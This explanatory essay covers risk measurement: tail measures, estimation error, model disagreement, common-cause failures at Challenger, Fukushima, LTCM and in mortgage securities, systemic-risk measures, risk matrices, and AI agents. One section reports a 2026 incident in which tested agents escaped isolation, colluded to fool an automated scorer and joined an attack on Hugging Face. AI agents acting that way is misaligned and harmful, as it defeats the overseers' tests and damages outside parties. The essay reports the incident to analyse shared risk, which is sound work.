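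The conflict between subadditivity and robustness to extreme losses is easiest to see in measures that take a weighted average of the ranked losses. To be subadditive, such a measure must give each loss at least as much weight as any milder one. The worst loss therefore always counts, and if it is large enough, it can move the result by any amount. VaR avoids this by giving no weight to losses beyond its threshold.

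Whether ES is too unstable depends on whether the $25 million figure is an error or a real loss. The bank would prefer a measure that barely reacts if a clerk added a digit, but a real loss of that size is the most informative entry in the record. Emmer and colleagues note that very large losses in finance and insurance are usually real, and that reinsurers may well record large claims more accurately than small ones. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that the classical definition of robustness does not suit risk measurement. They propose an index of how robust a measure is, so that robustness can be balanced against sensitivity.

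The estimation method also matters. Cont and his co-authors found that estimates of 99 percent ES were much steadier when they fitted a bell curve to the losses than when they averaged the worst losses directly. But the bell-curve estimate is steadier partly because it assumes the shape of the tail, which is what the bank most needs to learn.

The table compares the three measures on the four wishes and on the concentration problem.

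| Property | VaR | ES | Expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the size of the worst losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subadditive | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Limited reaction to one extreme observation | Usually | No | No |
| Has a scoring rule of its own | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives no discount when one factor drives all losses | Yes | Yes | No |

### Five observations and a heavy tail

Five days are a very small sample for any metric the bank calculates from them. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) estimates the size of the resulting errors. Danielsson and Zhou split the daily returns of liquid American stocks from 1926 to 2014 into periods of equal length, then repeatedly redrew blocks of days from each period to see how much the estimates varied. With 300 days of data, the 99 percent confidence interval for 99 percent VaR ran on average from 65 to 149 percent of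 the estimate. With 5,000 days, or about twenty years, it still ran from 84 to 120 percent.

ES was less precise than VaR with 1,000 or 5,000 days of data. With 300 days, the interval for ES was narrower, at 63 to 128 percent, but this is weak evidence for ES because a redrawn record cannot contain a loss worse than the worst in the original. The method therefore understates how far off a tail estimate from a short record can be.

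Banks rarely have twenty years of useful data. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Danielsson and Zhou write that banks typically have perhaps one to five years' worth, because new instruments and market changes make older data less relevant.

The size of the error depends heavily on the tail. In a heavy tail, the chance of a loss greater than x falls only as a power of x:

P(L > x) ≈ c × x^(−a)

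The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. If a is 3, a loss twice as large is eight times as rare. Under a bell curve, a loss of six standard deviations is more than a million times as rare as one of three.

Danielsson and Zhou found an average tail index of 3.31 for their stocks. For an ES estimate that averages the k worst observations, they derived a standard error, as a share of ES, of approximately

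√[2(a − 1) / (a²(a − 2)k)]

With five observations, this comes to about 25 percent at an index of 3.31 and about 70 percent at an index of 2.2, though both figures are rough because the formula is meant for large samples. The error grows without limit as the index approaches 2. They also compared the two Basel measures and found that 97.5 percent ES is less precise than 99 percent VaR whenever the index is below 6, as it was for every stock in their data. At the average index, the standard error of ES is about 19 percent larger than that of VaR.

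When the index is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and averages converge much more slowly. An analyst normally needs four times as much data to halve the error of an average. She needs eight times as much when the index is 1.5 and 64 times as much when it is 1.2. When the index is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and her estimate tends to keep growing as she adds data.

Short records also tend to give averages that are too low. The rare-loss system from the first section, which loses 1,000 one year in a hundred, has an expected loss of 10 a year. An analyst with fifty years of records has a 60 percent chance of seeing no loss and estimating zero. Otherwise, she estimates 20 or more. Her estimate is never close to 10, and it is more likely to be too low than too high. Similarly, García-Risueño (2025) warns that ES calculated directly from past losses depends strongly on the length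 of the record. Such an estimate is too low on average, because a short record usually lacks the most extreme losses.

### Six models and one portfolio

Even an analyst who has chosen the right model faces estimation error. In practice, there is also uncertainty about the model, because several look reasonable and produce different results. The vendors in Marshall and Siegel's experiment got different results even though they had implemented the same method, and banks do not all use the same method.

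*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) applies six of the most common methods for estimating VaR to the same portfolios. The simplest ranks past losses and reads the VaR off the ranking. Others update an estimate of volatility each day, and one fits a separate curve to the tail. For each day, the paper divides the highest of the six VaR figures by the lowest. If all the models were good, this ratio would be close to 1.

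For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. It peaked at 9.52 in the 1987 crash, 2.02 in the 2001 recession and 6.74 in the 2008 crisis. For the insurer AIG, which the American government rescued in September 2008, it reached 13.89 during the crisis. At that ratio, one standard model could estimate AIG's daily loss at the 99 percent level as $2 on a $100 holding, while another estimated it as almost $28.

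A ratio somewhat above 1 is no cause for alarm, since even good models make estimation errors and the ratio uses only the highest and lowest of the six results. One bad model could also inflate it, but Danielsson and colleagues found that no single model was responsible for the large ratios, and that none was consistently the highest or the lowest.

Risk models that agree in calm markets can disagree in a crisis, partly because they weight past data differently. When markets suddenly become volatile, a model that gives most weight to recent days raises its estimate within days, while one that counts the past 1,000 days equally takes far longer. The disagreement is probably also a surprise because of how the models were selected. Risk managers chose them largely on their performance in calm markets, and would likely have dropped any that disagreed sharply with the others. Agreement in quiet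 years is therefore poor evidence that the models will agree in a crisis, and the data contain very few crises.

Switching from VaR to ES did not reduce the disagreement between models. The researchers repeated the exercise with the Basel Committee's 2013 proposal, which combined 97.5 percent ES with overlapping ten-day periods. The average ratio for the S&P 500 rose to 2.63, and the peak for AIG in the 2008 crisis rose to 41.85. Most of the increase came from the overlapping periods, which count the same extreme day up to ten times. The change from VaR to ES added only a moderate amount. A bank that reports one ES figure in a crisis has still chosen among models whose results may differ by a factor of ten, and readers cannot see that disagreement from the figure alone.

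During the financial crisis, Danielsson complained in the abstract of *Blame the models* (2008) that having a number for risk seemed to matter more to people than having a correct one. He added that the models are useful for frequent small events, which is roughly what banks first built them for.

### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

Estimates of the same risk can differ by far more than a factor of ten. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, describes how people at NASA and its contractors estimated the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management.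 Feynman noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The estimates for the main engines alone differed almost as much. NASA management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

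Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth launch. The twenty-four successful flights before it could not establish whether the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, because twenty-four successes in a row were likely either way. The probability of that record was 79 percent if the risk was 1 in 100 and almost 100 percent if it was 1 in 100,000.

A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and believed that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. For the main engines, he counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation. Thirteen were in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engines were improving. He guessed that at least one more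 surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission took about 500 seconds, the chance was roughly 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

NASA officials rejected the comparison with earlier rockets because those rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be close to 1.

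Someone who had to report a single figure for the risk of losing a shuttle might have split the difference between the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 and management's 1 in 100,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 3,000, would have looked like a considered estimate while hiding the disagreement. Reporting both figures would have led readers to ask why managers were a thousand times more confident than the engineers they relied on for information. Feynman suggested that either management was exaggerating the shuttle's safety to secure funding, or it sincerely believed its figure and had almost no communication with its own engineers. Either would have been a serious fault in how NASA judged safety, and neither estimate alone would have revealed it.

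Feynman could not tell who was right from the size of the gap between the estimates. He had to examine test records and cracked turbine blades, and even then he would say only that the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent". By the time the shuttle programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68 flights.

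## Shared causes: why the risks of the parts do not add up to the risk of the whole

Feynman and NASA's managers disagreed about the risk of one vehicle. A system with many parts raises a further problem, because even correct estimates of each part's risk are not enough to work out how likely the parts are to fail together.

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Only then is the chance of both the product of the separate chances:

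P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together on average. It does not show why they move together, and a correlation of zero does not guarantee that they are independent. For example, a trader who sells insurance against large moves in share prices in either direction loses money in both crashes and booms. Her losses can have zero correlation with the market's returns even though the market determines them completely.

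In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts directly, as when a flood stops two pumps. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". In contagion, the failure of one part causes another to fail, as when a pump bursts and floods its neighbour. Both appear in the records as correlation, but they need different remedies. A wall between the pumps protects against the burst but not the flood. Protecting against the flood would require moving one pump uphill.

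### Two pumps

A hypothetical plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone. Each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel or the same mistake in maintenance. With q for the failure probability of one pump and β for the shared fraction,

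P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

or about once in 10,000 demands. Each pump is exactly as reliable as before, but the plant is a hundred times as likely to lose both.

Engineers call this the beta-factor model. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a PTC software manual. A third pump would therefore hardly help. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of losing all of them to one in a billion, but with the shared cause the chance stays at about one in 10,000.

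The correlation between the two pumps' failures is only about 0.1, which would look weak in most settings. It matters a lot here because two independent failures almost never coincide, so nearly all double failures come from the shared cause.

Testing each pump separately gives no information about β, and a plant that needed its pumps once a month would see both fail only about once in 800 years. Engineers therefore have to estimate β from the pooled records of many plants or from judgement. The model's all-or-nothing assumption is also crude, since real shared causes often leave some equipment running.

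### Thirteen generators and one flood

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. Emergency diesel generators started at all six reactors. Less than an hour later, a tsunami that reached a height of 14 to 15 metres on shore overwhelmed seawalls designed for 5.5 metres. According to the IAEA's report on the accident, only one of the thirteen generators kept supplying power.

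If each generator had failed once in 100 demands, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least twelve of the thirteen would have been roughly 1 in 10²³. Their failures were not independent, although the generators used two different cooling methods. Ten were water-cooled and needed seawater pumps, which stood unprotected on the shoreline. The other three were air-cooled. Two of these appear to have stayed dry, but water damaged their switchgear, which was in a basement. The third, at Unit 6, was on higher ground and kept working.

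Nuclear engineers rely on "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can make up for it. The flood disabled equipment in the first three layers at once. At Units 1, 2 and 4, workers also lost the battery power they needed to read their instruments. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

Contagion between units made the accident worse. Hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed back through a ventilation system into the building of Unit 4, which exploded even though its reactor was shut down for maintenance. But a power line between Units 5 and 6 helped by letting the surviving generator supply both. The other reactors had no such line to it.

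Investigators have disagreed about how much of the damage the flood caused. The Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which Japan's parliament appointed, thought the earthquake might have damaged safety equipment at Unit 1 and that one of the unit's emergency power supplies might have failed before the water arrived. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later examined that power supply and concluded that the tsunami had disabled it. The answer affects how engineers should protect a plant, but an earthquake, like a flood, is a shared cause.

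Between 2007 and 2009, the plant's owner, TEPCO, ran trial calculations that gave a tsunami height of about 15 metres, but it took no interim precautions while experts reviewed the method. The parliamentary commission found that the regulator at the time had told operators not to worry about a complete loss of power, partly because the probability was small.

Core damage frequency, the usual measure of a reactor's risk, is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. It is the main result of what the National Academies describe as a Level 1 assessment. Later levels cover the release of radioactive material and the harm it does. Core damage frequency would not have shown how many reactors an accident could involve.

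Two reactors at one site might each have a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year. If their accidents never coincide, the site has an accident about once in 5,000 years, and each accident damages one core. If they always coincide, the site has an accident once in 10,000 years, and each accident damages both cores. The core damage frequency per reactor and the average number of cores damaged per year are the same in both cases. But two simultaneous accidents can release more radiation than one, and the same staff must deal with both. At Fukushima, explosions at one reactor interrupted work at others.

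The American study *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) shows how large the overlap can be at a real site with two nearly identical reactors. It estimates one reactor's core damage frequency at 1.25 in 10,000 per year of operation. If the two reactors were independent, the chance of both suffering core damage in the same year would be about 1.6 in 100 million. The study's estimate for both is 1.3 in 100,000, more than 800 times higher.

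Earthquakes account for 53 percent of that joint figure, and loss of the water system that cools essential equipment for another 25 percent. The dependence is strongest in the two most violent classes of earthquake, where the study assumes that anything that destroys one core also destroys the other.

These estimates are uncertain and probably somewhat too high. Data on shared failures between reactors are so scarce that Cooper and Kuritzky, who work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used generic and deliberately cautious values, such as a 20 percent chance that a shared failure within one reactor also affects the other. But no plausible correction would bring the result near the figure that assumes the reactors fail independently. Cooper and Kuritzky also note that risk assessments have traditionally covered one reactor at a time, which leaves out this overlap.

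### Sixty thousand trades

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose partners included leading finance theorists. In 1998, it had more than 60,000 trades on its books, in bonds, shares and derivatives across North America, Europe and Asia. It told others that its risk resembled that of an ordinary investment in the S&P 500, but that its returns were almost uncorrelated with shares.

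Diversification of this kind depends heavily on correlation. If a fund has n equal trades, each with a standard deviation σ, and every pair has the correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √[n + n(n − 1)ρ]

For 100 trades with a standard deviation of $1 million each, the standard deviation of the total is $10 million if ρ is zero, $33 million if ρ is 0.1 and $71 million if ρ is 0.5. A loss of $70 million is therefore a seven-standard-deviation event if ρ is zero, but an ordinary bad result of about one standard deviation if ρ is 0.5. With ρ at 0.1, splitting the same money among a thousand trades with a standard deviation of $100,000 each would reduce the total's standard deviation only from $33 million to about $32 million.

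According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), LTCM had spread its money across markets but not strategies. In most of these markets, it was betting that unusually wide price gaps between safer and riskier assets, or between more and less easily sold ones, would narrow.

On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily traded assets, and the gaps widened everywhere at once. That month, LTCM lost $1.8 billion of its $4.1 billion in capital. In September, fourteen firms put in $3.6 billion and received a 90 percent stake in the fund.

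The Working Group considered excessive borrowing the main policy problem, and with reason. LTCM started the year with $4.8 billion in capital and held assets of over $125 billion at the end of August. On those figures, a 4 percent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. But the borrowing was connected to the correlation estimate, because a fund that believes its trades will offset each other has reason to think it can borrow more.

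LTCM and other firms had estimated their models largely with data from calmer periods. Longer histories would have helped only partly, because LTCM held so much of certain markets that it could not sell without pushing prices further against itself. Its creditors would have faced the same problem if they had tried to sell its assets after a default.

Those creditors had limited their own dealings with LTCM, but none had checked its total risk. According to the Working Group, LTCM estimated that a default could have cost its seventeen largest trading partners $3 billion to $5 billion. In *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found a similar gap in supervision. Regulators for each industry still focused on individual firms and markets and had failed to address the links between industries.

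### One correlation for a pool of loans

LTCM could at least estimate correlations from years of market prices. For mortgage securities, the relevant event was a nationwide wave of defaults in the United States, which recent data did not contain.

A popular way to model joint defaults came from Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*. In a common simplified version, every borrower has a hidden score:

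Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M stands for conditions that affect everyone, such as the national economy, and Zᵢ for the borrower's own luck. Both are normally distributed. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a cutoff, which the analyst sets to match the estimated chance of default. One parameter, ρ, describes how strongly all the loans depend on shared conditions.

The table shows what this model implies for a very large pool of loans. An investor in the pool's safest slice loses money only if more than 20 percent of the loans default with no recovery.

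| Chance that each loan defaults | ρ | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.30 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 2.0% |

In the first three rows, the expected share of defaults is always 5 percent, but raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a loss on the safest slice about 200 times as likely. An analyst who looked only at the average quality of the loans would see no difference.

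In the last row, doubling each loan's chance of default while leaving ρ unchanged does almost as much damage as raising ρ, which is a reason not to blame everything on correlation. Before 2008, lenders were making worse loans than the records suggested, so the models used default rates that were too low as well as doubtful correlations.

Banks then built new securities out of the riskier slices of many mortgage pools. Pooling these slices reduces risk if losses have local causes, because different pools would suffer in different years, but it helps very little if house prices fall nationally and the slices fail together. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the rating agency Moody's had too few past defaults to measure the correlations between mortgage securities and relied partly on its analysts' judgement. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities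 it had given its top rating in 2006. The supposedly safe slices that UBS held came from the same market.

Traders already had evidence that one parameter was not enough. In the market for pools of corporate debt, the prices of different slices of the same pool implied different values of ρ, which should not happen if the model is right. The bell curve also makes the model's borrowers nearly independent in the most extreme conditions, unless ρ is 1. In Cooper and Kuritzky's earthquakes, by contrast, dependence is strongest in the worst events.

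### CoVaR and SRISK

After the crisis, economists built measures of systemic risk, the risk that the financial system as a whole fails. Two of the best known are CoVaR and SRISK.

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, asked how bad losses across the system could be when one particular bank is in trouble. CoVaR is the system's VaR on the condition that the bank's loss equals its own VaR:

P(L_system ≤ CoVaR | L_bank = VaR_bank) = α

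The bank's contribution, ΔCoVaR, is this figure minus the one for a day on which the bank has a typical result. If all losses follow a bell curve, then at the 99 percent level

ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × ρ × σ_system

where ρ is the correlation between the bank's losses and the system's. Suppose the system's losses have a standard deviation of $10 billion. A bank with a correlation of 0.2 has a ΔCoVaR of $4.7 billion, while one with a correlation of 0.8 has a ΔCoVaR of $18.6 billion, even if the two banks have the same VaR. The measure therefore separates banks that look identical one at a time.

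ΔCoVaR also detects the risk from small banks that behave as a herd. If a large bank split into ten identical small ones that always lost money together, each would have the same ΔCoVaR as the original. Adding up the banks' figures therefore does not give a total for the system.

CoVaR cannot distinguish contagion from a common cause, as Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge. A high value may mean that the bank's losses spread to others, or only that it holds the same assets as they do. Like VaR, CoVaR also does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold. The relevant data are scarce. The worst 1 percent of days for the system, among the worst 1 percent for the bank, amount to one trading day in 10,000, or about one in forty years, so analysts have to supplement the data with a statistical model.

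SRISK, from a paper of that name by Brownlees and Engle (2017), is the amount of capital a firm would be expected to lack in a severe market decline, such as a 40 percent fall over six months. Let D be the firm's debt, W the market value of its shares, k the share of assets it should hold as capital, and d the fraction of its share value it would lose in the decline. Then

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − d)W

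For example, a bank with $920 billion in debt and shares worth $80 billion exactly meets an 8 percent requirement. If its shares lost 60 percent of their value in the decline, they would be worth $32 billion, and the bank would be about $44 billion short of the requirement. Unlike ΔCoVaR, SRISK reflects a firm's size and borrowing directly, and an analyst can add the shortfalls of different firms.

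Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the most dangerous American firms in early 2005. That is a good result, but they designed the measure after the crisis, knowing which firms had failed. SRISK also depends on an assumed market fall and on share prices, which can be high just before a crash. It does not measure how one firm's failure would damage another.

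Both measures usually rely on share prices, so they would not have covered LTCM, which was a private partnership. Tests of many systemic-risk measures together also suggest that no single measure is enough.

### Agents that share a model

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Developers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and a flaw in the agent is a shared cause of failure even if the copies never interact. Suppose an agent mishandles one task in 1,000. If its errors are random, 1,000 copies working on the same task will produce about one failure. If the error comes from a flaw that a particular task always triggers, all 1,000 copies will fail on that task. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but running more copies does not spread the risk in the second.

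An incident in July 2026 also involved contagion. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

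The agents had a common reason to misbehave. Some of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and many agents given an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat. Once they were in contact, they worked together to fool the automated scorer, which led to the attack. METR found that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

The agents also divided the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the shared message board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received tasks traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and in this way the group reached milestones that METR believes no agent could have reached alone.

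Testing one agent in isolation could have caught part of this, since many agents tried to cheat before they met any others. But it could not have measured how quickly a method would spread or what several hundred agents could do together. An average over all the agents would not have helped much either. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5 percent of them, and 700 unrelated lapses would produce the same rate.

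OpenAI set the period and questions that METR's account covers, and it could remove non-public information. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. The data missed a small part of the activity, and there was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the main finding that the agents under investigation coordinated.

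Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the participants ran mainly on an internal OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Both models came from the same developer, so their behaviour may have had shared causes in training. Agents on either model could also read the same messages, so using several models would not have been enough to keep their failures separate.

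## Harms without a common unit: composite scores, risk matrices and sets of acceptable options

The measures in the earlier sections each count harm in one unit, such as dollars, megawatt-hours or damaged reactor cores, but many systems cause several kinds of harm. Hospital patients catch infections and fall, and an AI agent could lose money, expose private records and break a regulation. To combine such harms into one number, an analyst has to choose a scale and a weight for each, and decide whether a good result on one may offset a bad result on another.

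Suppose that in one year North Hospital has 10 infections and 40 falls, while South Hospital has 20 infections and 15 falls. If an infection counts as two falls, North scores 60 and South 55, so South looks safer. If an infection counts as three falls, North scores 70 and South 75, so North looks safer. The ranking changes when an infection counts as 2.5 falls.

The scale can change the ranking too. Analysts often express each count as a percentage of the worst hospital's count and then average the percentages. North then scores 75 and South about 69. If a third hospital with 5 infections and 80 falls joins the comparison, North's score drops to 50 and South's to 59, so their ranking reverses even though neither hospital's counts have changed.

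A sum also lets a hospital offset any number of extra infections by avoiding enough falls. Multiplying the two counts is no better, since a hospital with no infections would score zero, the best possible result, however many of its patients fell. A regulator can set a separate limit for each harm, which prevents offsetting but doesn't rank the hospitals that pass. Indexes that rank AI models by averaging benchmark results depend on the same choices.

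### The risk priority number

Car makers have long ranked faults by multiplying. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team of engineers lists the ways in which a part or a production step could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection is how likely the company's checks are to miss the fault, with 10 for one that they would almost never catch. The risk priority number (RPN) is the product:

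RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A deadly fault that is rare and fairly easy to catch might have ratings of 10, 2 and 2, for an RPN of 40. A minor fault with ratings of 3, 5 and 4 has an RPN of 60, so a team that repairs faults in order from highest RPN to lowest repairs the minor fault first.

The ratings are ranks, and the product of ranks has no clear meaning. A fault with an occurrence rating of 4 may be a hundred times as frequent as one rated 2, although the rating is only twice as high. If each step on all three scales stood for the same multiple, such as a tenfold increase, it would be correct to add the ratings, because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. The deadly fault would then score 14 and the minor one 12.

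Very different faults can also have the same RPN. The three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products. Slides by AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German car-industry groups, use an RPN of 80 as an example. Twenty-one combinations produce it, including 10, 8 and 1 (a deadly fault that the checks almost always catch) and 1, 8 and 10 (a trivial one that they almost always miss). Quality Digest (2020) compares ratings of 10, 8 and 3 with 3, 8 and 10, which both give 240. The few faults of the first kind that escape inspection can kill a customer, while the second kind is at worst a minor annoyance.

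In practice, the RPN probably did less damage than this arithmetic suggests. Teams already had to attend to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, and this rule would have covered the deadly fault above. A 2009 standard from SAE International, an engineers' association, also put less emphasis on RPN thresholds as the main reason to act.

AIAG and VDA dropped the RPN from their first joint handbook (AIAG, 2019). VDA QMC's brochure *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists this among the most important changes. Teams now look up their three ratings in a table, which gives an action priority of high, medium or low. According to PTC, severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) introduced the same method.

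With a table, a committee can judge each combination of severity, frequency and ease of detection directly instead of multiplying the scores. The committee still has to decide how to treat a deadly fault that is rare and easy to catch, and giving severity the most weight does not settle that. A team that finds forty high-priority faults also needs some other way to decide which to fix first.

### Risk matrices

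A risk matrix similarly combines two ratings. It is a grid with categories of frequency on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a risk level, usually shown as a colour. Public bodies use these grids to assess risks related to highway construction, terrorism and drinking water.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 percent. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Because choosing categories requires judgement, two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings.

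*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of a reversed ranking. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is a medium risk and ranks below the second. Yet the first machine loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix's ranking could still be right if ten pounds in one place does damage that scattered ounces do not, but that claim would need chemical evidence.

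Cox's harshest finding was that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how. Let risk be frequency times severity, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that for some group of hazards

frequency = 0.75 − severity

Suppose a simple matrix divides each of its two scales at 0.5, and each hazard's two values add up to 0.75. The product of the values measures the risk. The matrix rates a hazard as low risk if both values are below 0.5, which means that both are above 0.25 and their product is more than 0.125. It rates a hazard as medium risk if one value is above 0.5, which means that the other is below 0.25 and the product is less than 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low risk. A manager who trusted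 this matrix would get every comparison between the two levels wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

Severe hazards are often rarer because managers have worked hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour and her co-authors tested whether this pattern makes a risk matrix put risks in the wrong order, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but every risk the matrix rated medium still had a higher calculated value than any it rated low. Values within the low category covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3. The matrix misordered risks only after the researchers added hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

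Their calculated values also depend on judgement. They set the severity of HIV at 100,000 and that of Epstein-Barr virus at 100. In their data, 90 percent of donors carried Epstein-Barr and one in a million carried HIV, so the calculated risk was 90 for Epstein-Barr and 0.1 for HIV. The two risks would be equal only if HIV were 900,000 times as severe as Epstein-Barr. The test therefore shows that the matrix mostly agreed with the formula, but not that the formula ranked the risks correctly.

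Users also cannot add up the ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one. A plant manager with fifty risks rated low cannot work out from the matrix how safe the plant is.

### Why bank capital works

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that the risk from AI agents should not be expressed as a single number. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they describe the paper as preliminary and the views as theirs alone. They chose their simulation parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the dollar figures below show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

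They start from bank capital, the amount of its own money a bank can lose before it fails. They argue that a single capital figure makes sense because three things are true of financial losses, and that none of them is true of the harm agents cause.

Financial losses share a unit, so a bank can add a loss on bonds to a loss on mortgages and hold one reserve against the total. An agent might leak passwords, send money to the wrong account and breach a compliance rule, and Nagaraj and Lee think no exchange rate between these harms is defensible. Courts and insurers do price such harms, so it would be more accurate to say that people can set a rate but will not agree on it.

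Capital is also interchangeable, because a dollar of it covers a dollar of loss wherever the loss occurs. Safeguards on an agent include human review, the ability to undo its actions, and limits on its access, but they are not interchangeable in this way. For example, an institution cannot use spare reviewers to undo a payment. Safeguards also have diminishing returns. In one simulation, the first units of review each reduced the 99 percent VaR by about $4,056, and the last by $589.

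Finally, unlike lost money, which later income can replace, a leaked data set cannot be taken back. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that an institution has to prevent irreversible harm because no reserve can undo it. This is a good reason for prevention, but it does not show that one number cannot measure the risk. The deaths of Challenger's crew were irreversible, yet the chance of losing a shuttle was a meaningful number, and NASA badly needed a better estimate of it. The case against a single number therefore depends on the lack of an agreed unit and on safeguards that cannot replace one another.

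Much else in bank risk management carries over. The table condenses Nagaraj and Lee's comparison.

| Bank practice | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles for building, risk control and audit | The same roles | Yes |
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, graded by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Review of a model's design | Review of the agent's architecture and safeguards | Yes |
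| One common factor behind many defaults | An attack that affects many agents | Yes |
| Independent challenge of models | Red-teaming, in which testers attack the system | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Continuous monitoring | Activity records and tracking of model versions | Partly, because conditions shift and agents may recognise tests |
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | Partly, because data are few and soon out of date |
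| Loss given default | Severity, after detection and repair | Partly, because attackers can hinder both |
| Exposure at default | How far the agent's actions reach | Partly, because an attack can activate unused permissions |
| Expected loss as the product of those three | Expected harm as a product | In structure only, because the factors rise together |
| Working back from failure to its causes | The same, for catastrophic actions | Yes, and it matters more |
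| Economic scenarios | A range of possible attackers | In a changed form |
| Diversification | Pooling many agents | Not if they share a model |
| A model's output is an estimate | An agent's output is an action | No |
| Capital | Safeguards | No |

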